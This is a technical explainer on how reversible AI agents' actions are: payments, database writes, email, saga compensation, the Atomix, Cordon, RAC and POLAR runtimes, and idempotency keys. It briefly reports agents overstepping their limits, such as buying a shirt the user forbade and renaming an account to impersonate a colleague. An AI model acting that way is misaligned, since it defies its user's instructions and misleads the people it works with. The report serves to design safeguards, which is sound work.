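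Small payments can be just as final. The Richmond Fed describes transfers through FedNow, the central bank's instant payment service, as final and irrevocable. In *What if I send an instant payment transaction to the incorrect account number?*, Visions Federal Credit Union warns customers that if they enter the wrong account number, nobody can guarantee they will get their money back.

A "final" payment is one the sender can't take back through the payment system. The recipient can still return the money with a new payment, and a court may order that. Zhai and colleagues list a settled financial transaction as an irreversible action. That description fits a wire to a stranger much better than a card payment to a shop that accepts returns, because in practice the card payer doesn't have to rely only on the recipient's goodwill to get the money back.

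Public blockchains such as Bitcoin offer even fewer ways to undo a payment. No company operates the ledger, so no one has the authority to reverse a payment or to look up the recipient and ask for the money back. A new Bitcoin payment isn't final immediately, because the network can still replace a recent block of transactions with a competing one, though this becomes less likely with each block that follows. The companies that issue some digital tokens can freeze them at a particular address, which may stop a thief from spending them but doesn't return them by itself.

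An agent that pays by wire or blockchain loses the hold, void and chargeback that card payments offer. A mistaken $40 card payment can cost nothing if the shop hasn't captured it yet and a fee if it has, while the same payment by wire can cost the full $40.

### A database can roll back only before the commit

Databases group changes into transactions. A program opens a transaction, makes one or more changes and commits them, which makes them permanent. Before the commit, the program can issue a rollback, which tells the database to discard the changes. With the usual settings, other users can't see uncommitted changes, so a rollback meets all three conditions for exact restoration.

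Agents can rarely roll back a database transaction. The model can detect a mistake only after it receives the result of a call, and many tools commit before they return a result. Waghmare and Sufi tested one such tool on SQLite, a small database that stores its data in a file. Both updates had committed by the time the tool returned a result, so no transaction was open and the rollback that followed had no effect. A developer could keep the transaction open until the model finishes, but the database may then block other users from the same records, possibly for that whole time.

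After the commit, the shop can use an inverse write, a new change that puts the old value back. The runtime has to save that value before the agent overwrites it, and account for any changes others have made since. Suppose the shop's running total of refunds is $100. The agent adds $40 by mistake, and a colleague then adds a genuine $25, bringing the total to $165. Writing back the saved $100 would erase the colleague's entry, whereas subtracting $40 gives the correct total of $125.

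A change to a status such as "partly refunded" can't be undone by subtraction, so a careful inverse write changes the status back to "paid" only if it is still what the agent set. In the SQLite tests, a conditional write of this kind restored the record when nobody else had changed it, even if somebody had changed a different record. When somebody had changed the same record, the write matched nothing and left the later value alone. But if a colleague had since marked the order as partly refunded for a good reason, the status would still match and the inverse write would wrongly remove it. A version number that increases with every change prevents this, because the shop can then check that the agent's change was the last one.

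Undoing the creation of a table can delete data that someone else has since added. In the same tests, the agent created a table, another writer added a row, and an undo then deleted the table along with that row. The database matched its original state exactly, so a comparison with the old snapshot would have shown a perfect recovery despite the lost row.

If the damage covers many records, the operator may need a point-in-time restore. The database host keeps a full backup and a log of every later change. To recover, it loads the backup and replays the log up to a chosen moment, such as one minute before the agent's mistake. The restored copy lacks everything recorded after that moment, including real orders. Operators therefore often restore into a separate database and copy only the damaged records back, which preserves the later work but takes time and judgement. After a full restore,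 the database also no longer matches the records in every system outside it, as happened to PocketOS.

A write can have effects beyond the record it changes. A trigger is code that a database runs automatically when certain data changes. When the agent marks an order as partly refunded, a trigger might add a line to the accounts and place a message to the warehouse in a queue. A rollback before the commit removes both if they are in the same database. An inverse write after the commit removes neither, and it may fire the trigger again, so that the accounts show two adjustments and the warehouse gets a second message.

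Other programs may also have read the wrong value. If a nightly job copies the day's refunds into a tax report, correcting the order the next morning doesn't correct the report. Waghmare and Sufi's software can require a saved copy before a write, but it doesn't find these later effects, and their tests deliberately excluded outside observers. Whoever runs the agent has to know which triggers and readers exist, which may be the hardest part of the recovery for a database that has grown over ten years.

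### Email leaves the sender's control on delivery

When an agent sends an email, its runtime usually hands the message to an email provider's API. A successful reply often means only that the provider has queued the message. The provider's server then contacts the recipient's server using SMTP, the standard protocol for passing email between servers. If the recipient's server accepts the message, that server becomes responsible for delivering it or reporting a failure. An accepted message may still land in the spam folder, bounce later or go unread, but another organisation now holds a copy, and SMTP has no command for taking it back.

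The "undo send" button in programs such as Gmail cancels a message that has not yet been sent. Gmail waits for up to 30 seconds before it sends a message, and the button disappears once that time is up. The delay is a feature of the program that a person uses, so an agent that sends through a provider's API gets no such delay unless its developers build one.

True recall is possible where one organisation controls both mailboxes. Microsoft's Outlook, for example, can try to remove a message from the mailboxes of colleagues in the same organisation. If the shop's agent emails the wrong member of staff, recall may work, though the colleague may already have read the message or seen a notification. Recall doesn't work for the shop's customers, because they use other email services. A company can also delete a message from its own chat system, but people may already have read it.

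Researchers disagree about how to classify a sent email. Zhai and colleagues call it compensable, because the sender can follow up with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi call it irreversible, and Kang and colleagues score side effects on outsiders at zero. Zhai and colleagues differ from Waghmare and Sufi because they judge an email by whether the sender can reach an acceptable outcome, rather than by whether the information can return to where it was.

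Which standard matters depends on the content of the message. If the shop wrongly tells a customer that $40 is on its way, an apology an hour later repairs most of the damage. But if the agent sends one customer's home address to another, a second email can't undo the disclosure. An operator can't tell from the tool's name which kind of message the agent will send, so the stricter class is the safer default for an agent that handles other people's data.

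### When an agent buys the wrong thing

In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) imagines a customer who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The retailer has a record of an order from the customer's account, the agent's provider has a record of the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records are accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the task the customer set.

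The gap arises because the retailer sees only a valid access token that permits purchases, and the customer may have authorised the agent weeks earlier. The instruction for the current task stays with the agent's provider. Luitel proposes that the provider turn that instruction into a signed record of what the agent may do, which the retailer would check before accepting the order. If the record prohibited buying, the retailer would reject the order at checkout, before there was anything to undo.

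Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides part of this by recording the limits that the user approved and the information that each participant received, so people can consult these records in a dispute. It doesn't decide who bears the loss or specify how long companies must keep the records. The AI AGENT Act, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents acting for a user to keep real-time records of their actions. As Luitel points out, it wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence linking the different companies' records.

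Records matter because existing law often depends on whether the customer authorised the payment. US federal law protects consumers against unauthorised electronic transfers, but according to Vixio's *Fed Issues Final Rule On FedNow Transfers*, consumers can't get a refund if a scammer tricks them into making a payment themselves. The shirt purchase fits neither case neatly, because the customer gave the agent access to the account but forbade the purchase. A bank could argue that the access was authorisation enough.

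The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that almost every US state has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that can start an action or respond to one without a person reviewing it. Under section 10, an individual can avoid the effect of an error made while "dealing with the electronic agent of another person" only if that agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The individual must also report the mistake promptly, return or destroy what they received as instructed, and not have benefited from what they received.

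This rule covers a shopper who types 100 instead of 10 into a retailer's automated checkout that has no confirmation page. It doesn't apply to the shirt purchase, because the buyer's own agent made that mistake and section 10 covers an individual's error in dealing with someone else's agent. A retailer that shows a confirmation page has a further defence, even if the buyer's agent clicked through it in a fraction of a second. The shop with the mistaken refund has no claim under this rule either, because it is a business, not an individual.

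Another provision of section 10 could matter more for agents. If two parties agree on a security procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that party can avoid the effect of an error the procedure would have caught. A retailer that agreed to check signed spending limits and then skipped the check might fall under this provision. This reading is untested, since the drafters were thinking of errors in transmitted records, not of a program that acts against its owner's instructions. Under section 10, the parties' contract and the general law of mistake govern everything else.

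Section 14 of the same act makes that difficult because it allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no person was aware of their actions. A buyer therefore can't escape the purchase merely by showing that nobody looked at it. For a $30 shirt, the practical remedy is the retailer's returns policy, which compensates the buyer without settling who was at fault.

### The refund example, step by step

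The four steps of the shop's mistaken refund vary widely in how reversible they are. Waghmare and Sufi don't rate these steps, so the last column applies their definitions to the shop's situation.

| Step | Can the shop restore the earlier state? | What else can it do? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $40 to a card | Only if a person cancels it in Stripe's Dashboard within a short time, and Stripe allows cancellation for that refund | Ask the customer to pay the $40 again | R3, hard to recover |
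| Mark the order "partly refunded" | Yes, if the runtime saved the old status, nobody has changed the order since, and no outsider has used the new status | Correct the order and any reports or messages that relied on it | R1, restorable; higher if a trigger or an outside reader has acted on it |
| Email the customer | No | Send a correction | R4, irreversible |
| Write notes on the agent's own disk | Yes, if an earlier copy exists and nobody has added to the file | Delete the wrong entry by hand | R1, restorable |

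## Can actions be held back or compensated when a task fails?

A runtime can either let each action take effect immediately and compensate for the completed ones if a later step fails, or hold actions back until they are safe to release. Compensation cannot recall an email, so the runtime has to hold emails back. But while its actions are held, the agent has to continue without the real replies.

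### Sagas

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the saga in 1987 for database work that runs too long to fit in one transaction. A saga splits the work into smaller transactions that commit separately, and pairs each with a compensation. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, write it as:

S = T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, Cₙ, …, C₂, C₁

T₁ to Tₙ are the steps, and each C compensates for the step with the same number. If every step succeeds, no compensation runs. If step Tⱼ fails, the program runs Cⱼ₋₁, then Cⱼ₋₂, and so on back to C₁. It skips Cⱼ because each step should take effect completely or not at all, so a failed step should leave nothing to offset. The compensations run in reverse order because later steps often depend on earlier ones.

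Suppose the shop's agent refunds $40, marks the order, emails the customer and then opens its notes on the case, where it finds that the complaint concerned another order. The fourth step fails, and the saga works backwards:

| Step | Compensation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| T₃: email the customer | None; the shop can only send a correction | The customer has two contradictory emails |
| T₂: mark the order "partly refunded" | Set the status back to "paid" | The record is correct again, if nobody has changed it since |
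| T₁: refund $40 | Ask the customer to pay it back | The customer may refuse or never answer |

Taking the steps in a different sequence would have avoided most of this. If the agent had read its notes first, it would have found the mistake before changing anything. If it had also saved the refund and the email for last, a rejected refund would have left only the order's status to correct. Developers of ordinary software can set such a sequence in advance, but an agent usually picks each step after seeing the result of the last one, so its developers don't know the sequence until it has happened.

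A saga also exposes the result of each step before the whole task is finished, so the customer can see and spend the $40 before the shop discovers the mistake. Databases have a stricter method called two-phase commit, in which every participant first guarantees that it can commit, then waits for the instruction. Chang and Geng decided against it for agents because it takes more coordination and can leave participants stuck waiting.

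A compensation can fail, because it is usually another call to somebody else's system. The service may be down, the credential may allow bookings but not cancellations, or the deadline for a free cancellation may have passed while the agent was working on something else. If retrying doesn't help, a person has to take over. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that ends the whole rollback when a compensation fails and sends the user an error report. Any steps the rollback had not yet reached remain in effect.

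### Should a model choose the compensation?

Someone has to decide that "cancel_flight" compensates for "book_flight" and find the confirmation number it needs. Chang and Geng's SagaLLM system leaves much of this to language models. It plans a task for several agents, pairs each operation with a compensation, and records the dependencies between operations. If a flight booking fails, the system uses those dependencies to find which hotel and train bookings to cancel. According to Kang and colleagues, SagaLLM generates the compensations when it builds the workflow, before anything fails.

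Chang and Geng argue that conventional workflow software follows predefined paths and adapts poorly to unforeseen events. They don't trust a model to check its own work, so their system uses separate agents to validate results. They report that it produced more consistent plans than standalone models did in scenarios such as a Thanksgiving dinner and a wedding where a traffic alert disrupts one person's journey. Those scenarios involve a good deal of replanning, so they are weaker evidence of whether a model picks the right way to reverse a payment.

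Perera and colleagues object that a model can invent a compensation or pass it the wrong inputs. Their system, RAC, records every tool call in a log that survives a crash. When a call fails, RAC first retries it if the fault looks temporary, then queries a model for an alternative tool. If neither works, ordinary code goes back through the log and compensates for everything the agent has done. RAC looks for compensations in the developer's settings and in each tool's MCP description, where the tool's maker can name another tool on the same server as the compensation. It queries a model for one only if none is declared.

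People can review a declared compensation before it is needed. Without one, a model looking for the opposite of "create_refund" among the shop's tools might pick "create_charge". That would bill the customer's card for $40 without permission, and the customer could dispute the charge. A developer could instead declare a tool that sends a payment request or hands the case to staff. But declarations cover only annotated tools, and an MCP declaration can't point to a tool on another server.

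Perera and colleagues compared RAC and SagaLLM, mostly with the model Gemini 2.5 Flash. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, both had success rates of 97% to 100%, but the benchmark can count handing a customer to a human as a success. In telecom, the only industry where it also measures full completion, RAC completed 99% of the tasks and SagaLLM 2%.

On one planning problem in a second benchmark, REALM-Bench, SagaLLM used about 250,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) and took 646 seconds, while RAC used 10,000 tokens and took 15 seconds. On another, SagaLLM carried out 137 compensations and RAC none. Perera and colleagues say this is because SagaLLM made a new plan when something didn't fit the old one, and often cancelled work unnecessarily.

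Perera and colleagues also added problems with failures that the instructions didn't mention. In the hardest problem, the agent has to book flights for three people, but the third booking always fails, so it must cancel the first two. RAC managed this in two of three attempts and SagaLLM in one. An ordinary agent failed every time, even with instructions on how to recover. When the researchers switched to the more capable GPT-5.4, RAC and SagaLLM both failed all three attempts.

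RAC also asked a model for the pairs in most of these tests, so they don't settle whether a person or a model should choose the compensation. Where Perera and colleagues also ran RAC with hand-declared pairs, it succeeded just as often. The results therefore support using a log and fixed rollback code more than they support declared pairs. SagaLLM's published code failed to run. Perera and colleagues wrote to its developers, received no reply and repaired it themselves, so a better version of SagaLLM might have succeeded more often. They ran each problem only three times.

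If RAC can't find a compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this default so that harmless actions, such as printing text, wouldn't cause errors. In the refund example, however, RAC would treat the email to the customer as if it were a lookup. Waghmare and Sufi's rule of treating any unrecognised call as irreversible is safer, but it causes many false alarms.

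### Drafts, outboxes and shadow state

The simplest way to hold back an email is to save it as a draft. For example, the agent can write a message about a refund, and a person or another program can send it once the refund has gone through.

An outbox does the same for external actions in general. It is a stored list of calls that the runtime has prepared but not yet made. Business software has long used a version called the transactional outbox, in which a program saves an outgoing message in the same database transaction as the change the message reports. A separate process sends the message after the transaction commits, and a rollback discards the message along with the change.

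Shadow state is the equivalent for files and other local data. The agent edits a private copy and sees its changes when it reads the files again, while everyone else still sees the originals. If the edits are approved, the runtime later copies them to the originals. Otherwise, it discards them.

### How Atomix decides when to release an action

Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, combine compensation and delay in one runtime. A developer writes an adapter for each tool, a short piece of code that names the resources a call touches and puts its side effect into a class. The class determines when the tool runs:

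| Effect class | When the tool runs | What the agent receives | If the task fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, sometimes at a cost | Immediately | The real reply | Atomix runs the compensation |
| Bufferable, such as a local file write | At commit | A notice that the change is staged | Atomix discards the change |
| Irreversible, such as an email or a transfer | At commit | A notice that the call is queued | Atomix discards the call |

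An optional fourth class covers services that recognise repeated requests. Atomix calls those immediately too.

Mohammadi and colleagues give the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. The three bookings are reversible, so Atomix makes them immediately and the agent gets the providers' real confirmations. Atomix holds the email and reports it to the agent as queued. If one of the bookings fails, Atomix cancels the others in reverse order of dependence and discards the email.

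Atomix groups these calls into a transaction. While the agent works, Atomix records what the agent reads and which side effects each call has or will have. Once no calls are outstanding, the orchestrator, the part of the runtime that schedules the agents' work, seals the transaction, which closes the list of reads and side effects. If a late call would add a read or side effect, Atomix aborts the transaction.

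A sealed transaction may still have to wait, because another agent could be working on the same order. Atomix gives work a sequence number, which Mohammadi and colleagues call an epoch. It also keeps a number called frontier(r) for each resource *r*. The orchestrator may raise this number to *e* only when every transaction on *r* with an epoch below *e* has committed or aborted. Transaction *T* may commit when:

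frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every r in R(T)

R(T) is the set of resources that *T* has read or may change, and e(T) is the highest epoch among *T*'s recorded reads and side effects.

Suppose one agent is cancelling an order at epoch 7 while another is preparing a $40 refund on the same order at epoch 8. The refund must wait until the cancellation finishes. If the cancellation changed the record the second agent read, Atomix aborts the refund and schedules a retry with the current data. An agent working on a different order doesn't wait for either.

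A developer can also add a final check before the commit, such as confirming that the complaint and the refund concern the same order. Without such a check, Atomix releases the refund even if it is for the wrong order.

On commit, Atomix applies the staged changes, sends the held calls and treats the reversible calls as final. On abort, it discards what it held back and runs the compensations. It then labels each side effect "clean" if the compensation worked, "leaked" if an irreversible action had already gone out, or "unresolved" if the compensation failed, was missing or left costs such as cancellation fees.

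If the shop's agent ran on Atomix, Atomix would hold back both the refund and the email. When the agent found its mistake in the notes, Atomix would discard both and set the order back to "paid". The customer would get no email, and the shop would keep its $40.

Atomix still has a gap when a transaction contains more than one irreversible call, because it has to send them one after another. If the refund succeeds but the email provider keeps rejecting the message, Atomix can't take the refund back. It stops and records which call went out and which failed. Mohammadi and colleagues argue that no runtime can close this gap by itself. The services would have to offer a provisional step, and many web APIs and email servers don't.

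### What the tests of Atomix found

Mohammadi and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 on 30 tasks from the retail part of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. They gave each tool call a 30% chance of failing. Some failures came before the call took effect, some came after it took effect but before the reply arrived, and others were timeouts, duplicate deliveries or failed compensations. A task counted as clean only if it succeeded without duplicates, leftover effects or failed compensations.

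In a separate test, a workflow prepared an email that should not be sent, for instance because another tool had failed or a final check had rejected the task. The test ran 500 times for each method, with a real mail or web endpoint to receive anything that was sent anyway.

| Method | Clean tasks with 30% faults | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 57% | 0 |
| Checkpoint replay | 53% | 200 |
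| Saga compensation | 7% | 400 |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 3% | 0 |
| Lock, log and rollback | 3% | 0 |
| No protection | 0% | 500 |

In try-confirm-cancel, a service first makes a provisional reservation and later confirms or cancels it, much as a shop authorises a card and then captures or voids the payment. Two other methods, not shown in the table, finished 3% and 7% of the tasks cleanly. In a matching test with 500 valid emails, every method sent them all, so Atomix didn't reach zero by blocking everything.

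Atomix and checkpoint replay differed by a single task in the first test, 17 against 16, a statistical tie. They also tied in a larger comparison of 114 runs with 10% faults. Checkpoint replay did much worse on emails because it repeats calls after a failure, so it resends emails that have already gone out. Sagas leaked even more because they send first and compensate later.

The result also depends on how the faults are spread. When Mohammadi and colleagues injected faults in bursts, affecting about 12% of calls overall, Atomix finished 67% of the tasks cleanly, compared with 60% for an agent with no protection. Each method ran 30 tasks, so the difference is two tasks. The weaker methods had fewer separate occasions to fail when the faults came in bursts.

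In a test of coordination, four agents made conflicting changes to one order, such as cancelling it and altering its address. Atomix committed no conflicting changes in 100 runs, while agents with no coordination committed about five per run. A lock that reserved the order for one agent's whole workflow also prevented every conflict, but agents waited 112 milliseconds on average. In a combined test with conflicts, 30% faults and emails, Atomix finished 65% of runs cleanly, again tying with three older methods, which finished 62% or 63%. The reasons to choose Atomix over those methods are therefore shorter waits, fewer rejected changes and simpler adapters.

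### Limits of the prototype

Atomix depends on correct adapters. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately misclassified the irreversible email, 300 of the 500 invalid messages went out. In another test, adapters that listed too few resources let 66 conflicts through in 200 trials. Atomix also controls only the calls that pass through an adapter. If a colleague issues a refund in Stripe's Dashboard, Atomix doesn't detect that the agent's data is out of date.

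The prototype is a single Python process of about 2,000 lines. It records committed side effects so that it won't repeat them after a crash, but Mohammadi and colleagues checked this only with unit tests, which test individual pieces of code. They don't claim that the prototype works across several machines, which would require a shared store for the frontiers and a copy of the log on more than one machine.

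### Cordon: checking the whole task before release

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds back all of a task's external actions and checks them together. It keeps local edits in shadow state and external actions in an outbox, and records which earlier results the agent used to produce each new one. In the paper's example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a Slack message to colleagues. Each call looks normal, and the summary may not repeat the key verbatim. Cordon can still stop the message because its records link the summary to the key.

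Chen and colleagues tested this on 45 risky tasks, which included leaked secrets, hidden changes to sensitive settings and mass deletions. An unprotected agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Simplified versions of existing defences stopped 14, detected five too late and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. But the researchers designed the tasks around the kinds of risk Cordon looks for, so the result shows that the mechanism works as intended but doesn't measure how much harm it would prevent in ordinary use.

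Cordon added a moderate delay when the test granted every request for approval, raising the average task time from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds. With a policy of rejecting risky actions, the average fell to 23.6 seconds because Cordon ended the affected tasks early.

After a crash, Cordon leaves unsent actions in the outbox. It resends a dispatched action only if it has evidence that the first attempt didn't complete. Otherwise, it records the action for someone to review or compensate.

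### POLAR: refusing the call

Kang and colleagues' POLAR blocks any call it can't find a good enough way to reverse, so it blocks an email that Atomix would send at commit. They also built a version that asks the user for confirmation and another that only keeps a log, but they report comparative results only for the version that blocks.

One evaluation compared POLAR with a simplified compensation registry modelled on SagaLLM. On the airline tasks, POLAR scored higher than the registry with four of the six models and lower with the two strongest. With those two, an agent that used neither mechanism scored highest.

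The five systems would treat the shop's email to the customer quite differently:

| System | Before the task is complete | If the task then fails |
|---|---|---|
| SagaLLM | Sends the email | Runs whatever compensation the models planned |
| RAC | Sends the email | Runs a declared or model-chosen compensation; if it finds none, treats the email as harmless |
| Atomix | Holds the email until the transaction can commit | Discards the email |
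| Cordon | Holds the email until it has checked the whole task | Discards the email |
| POLAR, blocking version | Refuses to send the email | Has nothing to reverse |

### Somebody has to notice the mistake

A runtime can compensate for an action or discard a held one only if it receives a signal that the task has gone wrong. An outright error is easy to detect, but many agents fail without one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for an answer. The renaming and the message both went through, so neither would have triggered compensation.

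Wang and colleagues had a language model analyse 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, evidence against the mistake appeared before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Restoring the agents' own state would have been enough in 35 runs, but in another 56 the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agents would have followed again. Most of the tasks involved answering questions, so the proportions may differ for agents that handle payments.

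These results somewhat support holding actions back. The typical mistake came about a fifth of the way through a run, long before its consequences became visible, so a delay would often give a checker time to find the evidence. The agents mostly ignored that evidence, so the final check should come from separate code, another model or a person.

### When the agent needs the real reply

The main objection to holding actions back is that some tasks can't continue without the external service's real reply. If Atomix holds the $40 refund, the agent has no response from Stripe showing whether the refund will be accepted, and no refund identifier to put in the email. If the agent treats "queued" as "done" and tells the customer in a live chat that the money is on its way, a later abort makes that statement false. For this reason, Cordon counts the agent's final answer to the user as an external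 action and can hold it with the rest.

Holding back emails causes a worse problem when the agent needs to ask a question. Suppose it emails the customer to ask which item arrived broken. It can't finish the task without the answer, but a runtime that releases emails only at the end won't send the question. The developer has to split the task, sending the question in one transaction and issuing the refund in a later one. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend fairly short transactions, each covering one phase of the agent's work. But if the agent discovers a mistake during the second transaction, it can't withdraw anything the first one sent.

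Atomix avoids part of the problem by making reversible calls immediately, so an agent booking a trip learns at once whether the hotel has a room. Cordon holds external actions in its outbox, so the same agent might have to choose a flight before it knows about the room. Chen and colleagues found no loss of performance on τ-bench, where the agent scored 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it. That is weak evidence against the objection, because τ-bench's tools change a simulated database that software can easily copy and restore. The Atomix tests don't resolve it either, because the irreversible confirmation in the combined test was the last step, so no later decision depended on its reply.

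Services can reduce the conflict by returning a real result before an action becomes final. A card authorisation shows whether the bank approves a payment while the shop can still cancel it. Stripe has no equivalent hold for refunds, but the agent can look up how much of the charge is still refundable, which is most of what it needs to know. That amount can go out of date if the runtime holds the refund for hours, so the runtime should repeat the lookup just before releasing the refund.

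Some calls have neither a provisional step nor a useful lookup. If a supplier ships goods only after a wire transfer arrives, the agent has to send the money before the task can continue. The runtime then can't wait until the end for a final check, so it has to check the recipient and the amount, or ask a person to, before making the transfer.

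## Why is it unsafe to repeat a timed-out call, and how do idempotency keys help?

Suppose the shop's runtime requests the $40 refund and times out after 10 seconds without a reply. The network may have lost the request, in which case the customer has received nothing, or it may have lost the reply after the payment service refunded the $40. The runtime can't distinguish these cases because it receives no reply in either.

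If the runtime repeats the call, it corrects the first case but pays the customer $80 in the second. If it doesn't, the second case is fine, but in the first the customer never gets the money.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, lists five possible states of a request: it never executed, it executed once, it is still on its way, it executed in part (for example, half of a batch), or it executed more than once. A timeout on a single refund fits the first three equally well. Li calls two states "observation-equivalent" if the caller is equally likely to get the same response in both and every lookup gives the same result until the effect becomes visible. Even a more capable model can't tell from the timeout which state the request is in, because the timeout doesn't contain that information.

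Some error messages are as ambiguous as a timeout. In Li's simulated services, a 500 (internal server error) can come back whether or not a refund went through. A 429 (too many requests) or a 503 (temporarily unavailable) in these simulations always means that the service did nothing, so the caller can wait and try again. Real services may be less consistent, so developers need to check the service's documentation for what each error means.

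### At most once, at least once, exactly once

Engineers classify systems by how many times one request can take effect. A caller that sends each request only once gets at-most-once behaviour, so the refund happens once or not at all. A caller that repeats the request until it receives a reply gets at-least-once behaviour, so the refund happens once or several times. The shop wants an exactly-once effect, where the refund happens once however many copies of the request arrive.

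A rule about when to resend cannot by itself guarantee that a request takes effect exactly once. The usual solution is for the caller to keep trying and the service to ignore repeats. Several copies of the request may still cross the network, but only one changes the ledger.

Li counts a duplicate whenever an action takes effect more times than it should, even if the agent later compensates for it. If the agent refunds $40 twice and the customer returns $40, the final balance is right, but the shop still paid twice and had to ask for its money back.

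A duplicate can also occur when the caller sends only one request. Services often receive work through a queue, a program that holds messages until the recipient has processed them. Many queues deliver at least once, meaning they send a message again if they don't get confirmation that the service has finished, which Li calls redelivery. If this happened to the refund request, the shop's runtime would send one request and get a normal success reply, but the service would carry out the refund twice. Nothing would prompt the agent to check, and by the time a check could find the duplicate, the customer would already have $80.

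### A refund that lands after 90 seconds

A careful agent might look before it repeats the call. After the timeout, it queries the payment service for refunds on the order, and reissues the refund only if it finds none. This lookup is a read-back. It works if the first refund has already gone through, but it fails if the first request is merely slow:

| Seconds after the first request | What happens | Total refunded |
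|---|---|---|
| 0 | The runtime sends the refund, which gets stuck in a queue inside the payment service | $0 |
| 10 | The runtime stops waiting | $0 |
| 20 | The agent looks for a refund and finds none | $0 |
| 25 | The agent reissues the refund, which goes through at once | $40 |
| 90 | The first request leaves the queue and goes through | $80 |

The service accepts both refunds because the original charge was $100. The lookup at 20 seconds correctly found no refund, but the agent wrongly assumed that none would appear later. A late commit is a request that takes effect after the caller has stopped waiting for it.

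Li chose the 90-second delay for a simulation and did not measure it at a real payment service, so the example shows what can go wrong but not how often.

Cancelling the first request doesn't reliably help, because the cancellation may arrive too late or the service may not act on it. For example, Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), which defines how agents and remote tool servers exchange messages, requires the server to treat a request as cancelled if the client closes its response stream. But the standard only recommends that the server stop work "as soon as practical", and it forbids the server to send anything more about that request. If a client cancels a refund request this way, the refund may still go through, and the client will get no further message about it.

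### Why looking first can't guarantee a single refund

Li proves that the problem in the table can't be solved by a better way of checking. The proof concerns a write that isn't idempotent and accepts no key. The call times out at time t₀, and Li compares two worlds:

- In W_absent, the request never executes.
- In W_late, the request executes at t₀ + δ.

Lookups may lag behind events. If the lag is λ, a lookup at time t shows only what took effect before t − λ. Now take any policy that decides what to do purely from what the caller can observe. Suppose that in W_absent this policy always gets the task done within time T of the timeout. Li's result is that the policy is then certain to produce a duplicate in W_late whenever:

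δ > T + λ

In W_absent, nothing will happen unless the caller reissues the request, so the policy must reissue it at some point before t₀ + T. In W_late, the original request has not yet taken effect at that point, and every lookup has returned the same result as in W_absent. The policy therefore reissues the request in W_late too, and the original then takes effect as well.

In the shop's case, T is 15 seconds, from the timeout at 10 seconds to the second request at 25. The original request takes effect 80 seconds after the timeout, and the lookup has no lag. Because 80 is greater than 15, the customer gets two refunds. More lookups between 10 and 25 seconds would all have come back empty. Reissuing at random doesn't help either, because a policy that reissues half of lost requests will also reissue half of late ones.

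The result doesn't apply to a policy that isn't guaranteed to finish. If the runtime never repeats a refund request, it can't cause a second refund this way, but customers whose requests got lost won't be paid until somebody notices. The agent can also hand the case to a person, who may learn more than the agent could if they ask the payment company. If they only look at a dashboard at 20 seconds, they won't see a refund either.

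### How long would the agent have to wait?

Checking works if the caller knows Δ, the longest time after the timeout that a request can still take effect. Li's rule is to wait until t₀ + Δ + λ before checking. By then, the original request either has taken effect and become visible or never will take effect.

Suppose the payment service guarantees that no request takes effect more than 120 seconds after a timeout, and its lookups lag by 30 seconds. The runtime timed out at 10 seconds, so it should check for the payment at 160 seconds. The original request took effect at 90 seconds and was visible by 120, so the agent finds it and doesn't send another. Each call whose outcome is unknown requires a 150-second wait after the timeout.

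The runtime needs both parts of that sum. An agent that knows about the 30-second lag might wait 30 seconds after the error and check at 40 seconds, when the original request is still in the queue. Agents in Li's experiments made this mistake, counting the documented lag from the error instead of from the unknown moment when the first request would take effect.

Few services publish a limit on how long a request can stay in flight, according to Li. Without one, the caller has to guess how long to wait, and any guess can be too short. In one of Li's experiments, delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours. Waiting five minutes was long enough in half of the test cases, and waiting an hour was long enough in 82%. Li chose the range of delays, so the percentages would differ for a real service. A service could create a limit by attaching a deadline to each request and discarding any that it hasn't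 completed in time.

The lookup must also identify the right refund. If a colleague had refunded $40 on the same order for another broken item, an agent that searched by order and amount would find that refund and wrongly conclude that its own had gone through. A reference in each refund's description, such as the complaint number, avoids this.

### What the service does with an idempotency key

An idempotency key lets the caller retry a request without knowing what happened to the first one. The runtime creates an identifier for this refund and sends the same identifier with the first request and any retry. The payment service then has to use that identifier to avoid issuing the refund twice.

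The service first inserts the key into a table that allows each key only once. The insertion must be atomic, so that no other request can act between the check and the write. If the service looked up the key and then added it in a separate step, two copies of the refund could arrive five milliseconds apart, both lookups would find nothing, and both copies would pay the customer. The AWS guidance page *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns* recommends conditional writes, in which the database creates a record only if none exists, so one of two simultaneous attempts must fail. The guidance describes a table kept by the agent's own system, but a payment service can use the same technique.

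If the key is already in the table, the service compares the new request with the old one. To do this, it can store a fingerprint of the first request, such as a checksum (a short value computed from the content). If the runtime sends the same key with $45 instead of $40, the fingerprints differ and the service should reject the request. Otherwise the caller might get the reply to the $40 request and treat it as confirmation of a $45 refund.

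A matching request may arrive while the first is still running. The service must not start the refund again, but it has no result to return yet. It can reject the repeat with a "still in progress" error, and the caller then retries later with the same key. Or it can hold the second request open and return the same result to both when the refund finishes.

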